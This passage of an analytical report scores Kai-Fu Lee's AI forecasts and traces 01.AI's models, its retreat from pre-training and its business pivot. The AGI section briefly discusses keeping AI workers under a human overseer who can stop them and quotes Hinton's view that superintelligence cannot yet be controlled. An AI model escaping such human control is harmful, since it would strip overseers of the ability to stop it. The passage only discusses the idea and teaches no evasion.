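Mathematicians can still defend Lee by arguing, as Tao and colleagues (2026) do in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, their real goal. But Lee's 2018 claim was about whether machines could do creative work at all.

Lee has since narrowed his claim. In August 2026 he said AI had no "right brain" and could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. That may be true, but hardly any people could have come up with them either, so the new claim covers only a handful of inventors, whereas in 2018 he promised safety to every working scientist and illustrator.

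Compassion is less clear-cut. Lee now grants that AI can fake empathy, but he said in 2024 that people would not accept the fake for "at least the next 50 years". His evidence includes a care robot in a home for the elderly. According to Parsons, the robot could call for help, play entertainment and order goods, but residents mostly used it to reach customer service because they wanted to talk to a person.

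In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that AI would make the diagnosis while doctors supplied the warmth. A study by Ayers and colleagues (2023) casts some doubt on that division. Health professionals who compared answers to patients' questions, without knowing who wrote them, rated 45% of a chatbot's answers as empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. But Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rate the same message as less empathetic when they think it came from AI.

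Many people accept it anyway. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The 50-year forecast already looks too strong as a statement about what everyone will refuse. It remains open, though, because trying a companion is far from preferring it to a friend or trusting it with a child.

### How *AI 2041* works and what can be checked

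*AI 2041* contains ten short stories by Chen, set around the world, each followed by a commentary by Lee. Lee wanted to avoid impossible inventions such as time travel, so the stories use technologies that he considered "likely to be feasible in 20 years". He made that judgment about the technologies, not the plots, so a plot event that doesn't happen shouldn't count as a failed forecast. In one story, for example, Americans spend 2028 arguing over whether to abolish a universal basic income.

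Most of the forecasts in the commentary are for 2041, but some can be checked now. Lee was right early about forgery. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, he wrote that "our future is one where everything digital can be forged", including speech, security footage and courtroom video. He expected the forgeries to come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to detect them. The image generators that spread from 2022 mostly used a different method, diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

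Lee also expected diagnostic AI to "exceed all but the best doctors" within twenty years. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, in which its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These were not real patients, and the doctors were not specialists, but progress is well ahead of Lee's schedule. He was wrong that AI for general practice would arrive "one disease at a time", since Microsoft's system handles cases from across medicine.

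Lee forecast that AI would become "our children's most effective teachers". Results from 2026 are mixed, and the forecast remains open. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks with a Google AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

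Lee was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. The book places them in cities designed for them, and in November 2021 he said he believed "firmly" that they would require changes to highways and cities, according to Mind Matters' *COSM 2021*. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers on ordinary American streets.

### AGI and danger

In 2018 Lee wrote that AGI was "many decades, if not centuries" away and that people might never achieve it, as quoted in AI and Faith's *AI Superpowers*. In *AI 2041* he made a slightly more testable forecast, that AGI would not arrive by 2041 because it still needed about a dozen breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning.

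The weak point in this argument is the number of breakthroughs it assumes are needed. Lee listed reasoning, creativity and strategic thinking among the problems that each seemed to need one, but researchers have since made great progress on all of them by training larger neural networks in new ways. Lee had partly foreseen this, saying in a 2021 Noema interview, *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, that models trained on unlabelled text kept improving with more data and computing power. But he also thought that AI might never reach AGI unless researchers found some other way to make it smarter.

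His forecast has 15 years left. Lee's own company, 01.AI, once had AGI among its aims, and others in the field expect AGI far sooner than he does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (2026). The two men may mean different things by AGI. Lee's list also includes emotions and consciousness, so he could insist that AGI had not arrived even if machines did nearly all human work. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so the forecast would be very hard to settle.

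At the TED AI conference in October 2025, Lee said he was "less afraid of AI becoming self-aware" in the short term than of criminals using it, or of companies racing so fast that they release products with exploitable flaws, VentureBeat reported. He expected "some terrible event" to serve as a wake-up call. In 2021 he had similarly feared that only a catastrophe would shock the world into regulating cheap autonomous weapons. The 2025 forecast can't be scored because he gave no date and didn't describe the event.

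In December 2026 he said that a company could soon add 10,000 AI workers, "each with IQ 300", but that AI has a "fatal flaw" because it can't be held accountable for what it does. He proposes putting the AI workers under a person who answers to the board and shareholders. That gives the company someone to blame, but it works as a safeguard only if the person can follow and stop what the machines are doing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November that we do not know how to keep a superintelligence under control (Forbes Australia, 2026).

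## 01.AI: Lee's attempt to build leading models and his retreat

### Founding and the first models

Lee founded 01.AI partly because of his forecast that software would split into American and Chinese halves. On a podcast quoted by The Wire China, he said he had seen the world "dividing up into parallel universes" and that Chinese businesses would fall far behind without a generative AI platform of their own.

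Rai (2024) reported in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’* that 01.AI reached its $1 billion valuation within eight months. Alibaba led a $250 million funding round and supplied some of the Nvidia chips that 01.AI trained on.

The valuation rested on Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), describes it and a smaller version with 6 billion. 01.AI pre-trained both on 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Chinese text. About one trillion would have made the most efficient use of the larger model's computing budget, but 01.AI kept going because extra training improves a small model, and small models are cheap to run. With its weights compressed to four bits each, the chat version of Yi-34B fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

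| Test (score out of 100) | Yi-34B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.3 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 83.0 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 81.4 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 |
| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 66.1 |
| Code | 32.1 | 54.8 | 38.4 | 65.3 |

Yi-34B beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams but did badly at writing code. On the LMSYS leaderboard in December 2023, its chat version scored 1,110, against 1,117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,243 for GPT-4 Turbo. The 133-point gap with GPT-4 Turbo means voters would prefer Yi's answer about 32% of the time. A year after ChatGPT's release, 01.AI had roughly caught up with the model originally behind it.

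01.AI trained Yi-34B's weights from scratch but based its code on Meta's Llama implementation, as the company states in its technical report. The code determines how a network is laid out, but its abilities come from the weights. The Wire China at first wrote that the model derived from Llama 2 and that 01.AI had apologised for not disclosing this. It later corrected both claims, saying that the model was not derived from Llama 2 and that the apology was about parameter errors.

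### Yi-Lightning and the promise to keep pre-training

In May 2024 Lee launched a larger closed model, Yi-Large, and a free office assistant for Chinese users called Wanzhi. He told Rai that 2024 would be "explosive" for generative AI applications in China and that 01.AI was nearing profitability. By October he had decided against launching any more consumer apps in China, because some competitors were spending more than thirty yuan to win each user, up from a little over ten. The company had still not made a profit by March 2025.

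Yi-Lightning came out on October 16, 2024, and tied for sixth place on LMSYS with Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI. Lee told TMTPost that 01.AI had trained it on 2,000 GPUs in six weeks for just over $3 million, which he put at 1 to 2% of Grok's cost. That works out to about $1.50 per GPU-hour, which is a plausible rental price but leaves little or nothing for salaries and failed experiments, so the full cost of developing the model was probably much higher.

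Yi-Lightning uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into small parts and runs only a few of them for each token. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges a "notable disparity" between the model's leaderboard rank and its results on academic benchmarks. 01.AI attributes this to its focus on practical use. But it also fine-tuned the model on human preferences, which the leaderboard measures, so the rank may overstate the model's ability.

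At the launch Lee denied rumours that some of China's six leading model start-ups had given up pre-training. He said that 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training" and that money and chips would not be a problem for any of the six as long as they had enough talent and determination. The other five were Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun.

01.AI broke the promise within five months. It began breaking up its pre-training team in mid-December. In January Lee said the company might still train models up to the size of Yi-Lightning, but by March it relied entirely on DeepSeek's models.

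Before Lee promised never to stop, there had already been a warning sign when the head of the pre-training team, Huang Wenhao, left for ByteDance in August, according to Wu and Lu (2025), in *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report*. Lee later said that he had been discussing a joint laboratory with Alibaba for some time before they announced it in January (KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*). He didn't say when the talks began, so it is unclear whether he already had doubts when he made the promise.

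His claim about money and chips can't be scored, because one can always say that a start-up that stopped lacked determination. Four of the six carried on. According to *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site, Z.ai and MiniMax went public, Moonshot and StepFun kept building foundation models, and Baichuan turned to medicine. The clearest counterexample is Lee's own company, which stopped because of the cost. In the same October interview, he said that fewer companies might do pre-training in future, which has been a better guide to what happened.

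### Competing accounts of January 2025

In the first week of January, Chinese media reported that 01.AI had sold its pre-training team to Alibaba. Lee denied the report on social media, then gave the news site 36Kr an interview, which KrASIA published in English.

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| 36Kr, as TechNode reported | 01.AI laid off its entire pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December, and Alibaba offered them jobs by the end of the month |
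| Unnamed sources, in Wu and Lu | Alibaba Cloud and 01.AI had agreed on a price for about 60 pre-training staff |
| Lee on WeChat, January 6 | 01.AI was not selling the team, its infrastructure or its computing resources |
| Lee in KrASIA, January 7 | Some staff had joined a joint laboratory led by Alibaba, and only technology giants could afford to train the largest models |

All sides agree that 01.AI reorganised both teams and that at least some of the staff moved to Alibaba's side. They disagree about whether Alibaba paid for them, and neither company has published the terms. When 36Kr asked whether the staff had been given a choice, Lee declined to give details. He also said that 01.AI could not have sold its GPUs because it owned none and rented computing from cloud services. Rai had reported eight months earlier that the company had stockpiled Nvidia chips. Both accounts can be true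 only if 01.AI had disposed of the stockpile before Lee spoke, or if another company had owned it.

01.AI began restructuring about a month before DeepSeek released R1, so the dates don't quite fit later accounts, which usually blame DeepSeek for the retreat. The Next Web, for example, writes that DeepSeek's releases ruined the economics of training and that Lee then conceded. DeepSeek's earlier, cheaper models may have played a part, but R1 can explain only the second step, when Lee gave up on smaller models too. He said Chinese chief executives had started asking for DeepSeek in late January, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*.

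### The economics of pre-training

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year to keep up with the frontier, and each user brings in $2 a year after the cost of answering their questions. The company would need 250 million users to break even. Lee made the same argument in March 2025, saying that only "hundreds of millions of users" could justify a pre-trained model. He thought Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance could justify one, "but the rest of us can't".

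Free open-weight models further weaken the case for training. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights can serve the same customers without paying F, so training its own model gains it only the extra profit per user, d, that its model earns over the free one. Training pays only if N × d is greater than F. If the company's model is no better than the free one, d is zero and training doesn't pay, however many users the company has.

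01.AI had about $14 million in revenue in 2024 and could afford a $3 million training run, but it stopped because one run wasn't enough to stay competitive. It would have had to keep paying for new and probably larger ones, with a rising chance that somebody would give away a better model. Under its arrangement with 01.AI, Alibaba would train very large "teacher" models, and 01.AI would use their output to train small ones.

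In his November 2025 Bloomberg interview, which the blogger mvark transcribed, Lee said that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to subsidise free models because AI was fundamental to their main businesses, such as shopping and search. If those companies stopped releasing weights, 01.AI would have to pay for access or fall behind.

Lee's argument also puts too much weight on the number of users. The relevant quantity is N × m, so a company whose customers each pay a lot can manage with far fewer of them. Anthropic did this by selling coding tools to businesses.

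### Which developers would survive

On March 20, 2025, Lee forecast that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would come to dominate in China. He said the leaders in the United States might be xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025)). According to a TechNode report on the forecast, the Chinese list left out all six start-ups, including his own. Lee had just quit the race himself, so he had an interest in believing that the others would have to quit too.

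The forecast has no deadline, so it can't be scored under this report's rules. The part about American companies has held up well so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously, and Google is still at the frontier. xAI is the doubtful pick, because the other three companies make the strongest American models as of the end of 2026.

The Chinese half looks much worse. Z.ai and MiniMax have both gone public in Hong Kong. In July 2026, Moonshot was planning to go public within six months at a valuation of $30 billion, according to The Next Web. Moonshot, which Lee had left off his list, also made Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the leading American models that summer.

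Lee repeated his doubts in November 2025, when an interviewer asked him about MiniMax and Moonshot. He said he admired their courage but thought it more prudent for small companies to build applications on the big companies' models. He expected the two companies to face an "uphill struggle" because he doubted they could raise enough money.

Lee may still be right in the long run. A stock market listing shows that investors will fund a company's next few models, but the company may still be unable to support itself on revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would not have covered much frontier training. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are also still competing, and DeepSeek plans its own listing in 2027. But Lee expected only three companies to remain, and 21 months later at least four of the start-ups he had ruled out, or their investors, disagree with that forecast.

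### Lee's change of mind about closed models

In March 2025 Lee thought that free models would destroy OpenAI's business. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI had spent $7 billion in 2024, that DeepSeek needed about 2% of that, and that people he met were cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions. He asked whether OpenAI's model was "even sustainable" and called what OpenAI had built a "house of cards". At a forum in Beijing later that month, he called open source "the only viable path forward" (Liang and Li, in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*).

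By October 2025 he had changed his mind. "I don't think open source models will win," he told the TED AI conference, according to VentureBeat. He compared open and closed models to Android and Apple's iPhone, and expected more apps to use open models but more money to stay with closed ones. This is a better forecast because it distinguishes popularity from revenue. It is also harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because it did nothing to help 01.AI, which builds on open models.

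In November he defended OpenAI's spending. He said most of it was meant to generate future revenue, and that two- to fivefold growth over the next three years could eventually justify the company's valuation, although he thought it was too high at the time. He still preferred the Chinese approach, which he considered more prudent for investors. A year later he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that American companies had good reasons to spend more, such as attracting the best researchers and giving them enough computing power to experiment.

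OpenAI's latest results give some support to both Lee's March position and his November one. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier (Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Lee had described this kind of growth. But the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a single quarter. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with roughly $1.24 of extra cost. OpenAI also told investors in October that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before (Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

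Anthropic is the stronger evidence against Lee's March view that closed models were unsustainable. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Its operating loss was $567 million, and by its own adjusted measure it made a profit of 15% of revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but a loss that large, followed by such a small operating loss, probably comes mostly from accounting items rather than running costs. Anthropic's commitments to spend nearly $900 billion are a bigger worry, because it will need many more years of growth to pay for them.

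The March claims had no deadline, so they can't be scored. The October forecast has no deadline either, but it fits the market of late 2026 well. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in three months, though they count sales through partners differently. Lee was right that free models would put pressure on prices. Dina notes that Bloomberg partly credited OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts".

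### 01.AI in 2026

01.AI now sells software to company heads. Its main product, which Lee calls "Boss AI", lets executives query data from across their organisation. He describes 01.AI as China's answer to Palantir, the American data-analysis firm. In his June 2026 interview with 宋, Lee compared a language model to a bright new graduate who knows nothing about the company. 01.AI therefore builds an "ontology", a structured description of who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes which decisions, and connects a fine-tuned open-weight model to it. The software runs on the customer's own machines, so sensitive data doesn't leave the company.

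About half of 01.AI's business comes from outside China, another reversal for Lee. In October 2024 he said 01.AI had given up on selling to companies abroad, because business customers everywhere mostly buy from local suppliers. He has since found foreign buyers, including governments, who want AI that no other country controls. 01.AI is helping develop a Kazakh language model called AlemLLM, according to 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026). Lee has ruled out the United States, where buyers are wary of Chinese software.

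The reported orders are large for a company of about 240 people. 宋 puts them at roughly 500 million yuan ($70 million) in 2025 and 1.5 billion yuan in 2026. The introduction to the interview describes the 2026 figure as contracts already counted, but one of the questions calls it a target. Lee said that 10 to 15% of his meetings with chief executives led to a deal, which would be only 10 to 15 deals from the hundred or so he met. He spoke of contracts worth tens of millions of yuan each, so those meetings alone probably can't account for 1.5 billion, although projects for local governments might. Orders also aren't the same as revenue, and outsiders will know more when 01.AI publishes its first annual results, for the year ending in December 2026.

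Local governments are both customers of 01.AI and investors in it. The company has projects with authorities in Wuhan and Neijiang, and Hangzhou's October investment came with a move of its headquarters from Beijing to the city's Linping district. Lee told Zhang that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and that he needed a supportive city if the company was to go public the next year. It is not yet known whether 01.AI will list in Hong Kong in 2027, but it is unwinding its offshore holding structure to prepare and was raising a final private round in July.

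In November 2026 Lee made a new forecast that fits his new business. He said that in three years Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably be worth more in total than its foundation model developers. The forecast comes due in November 2029. It is bold, since press reports put Anthropic's expected value at listing at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Any score will depend on how one counts companies that do both, such as Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.
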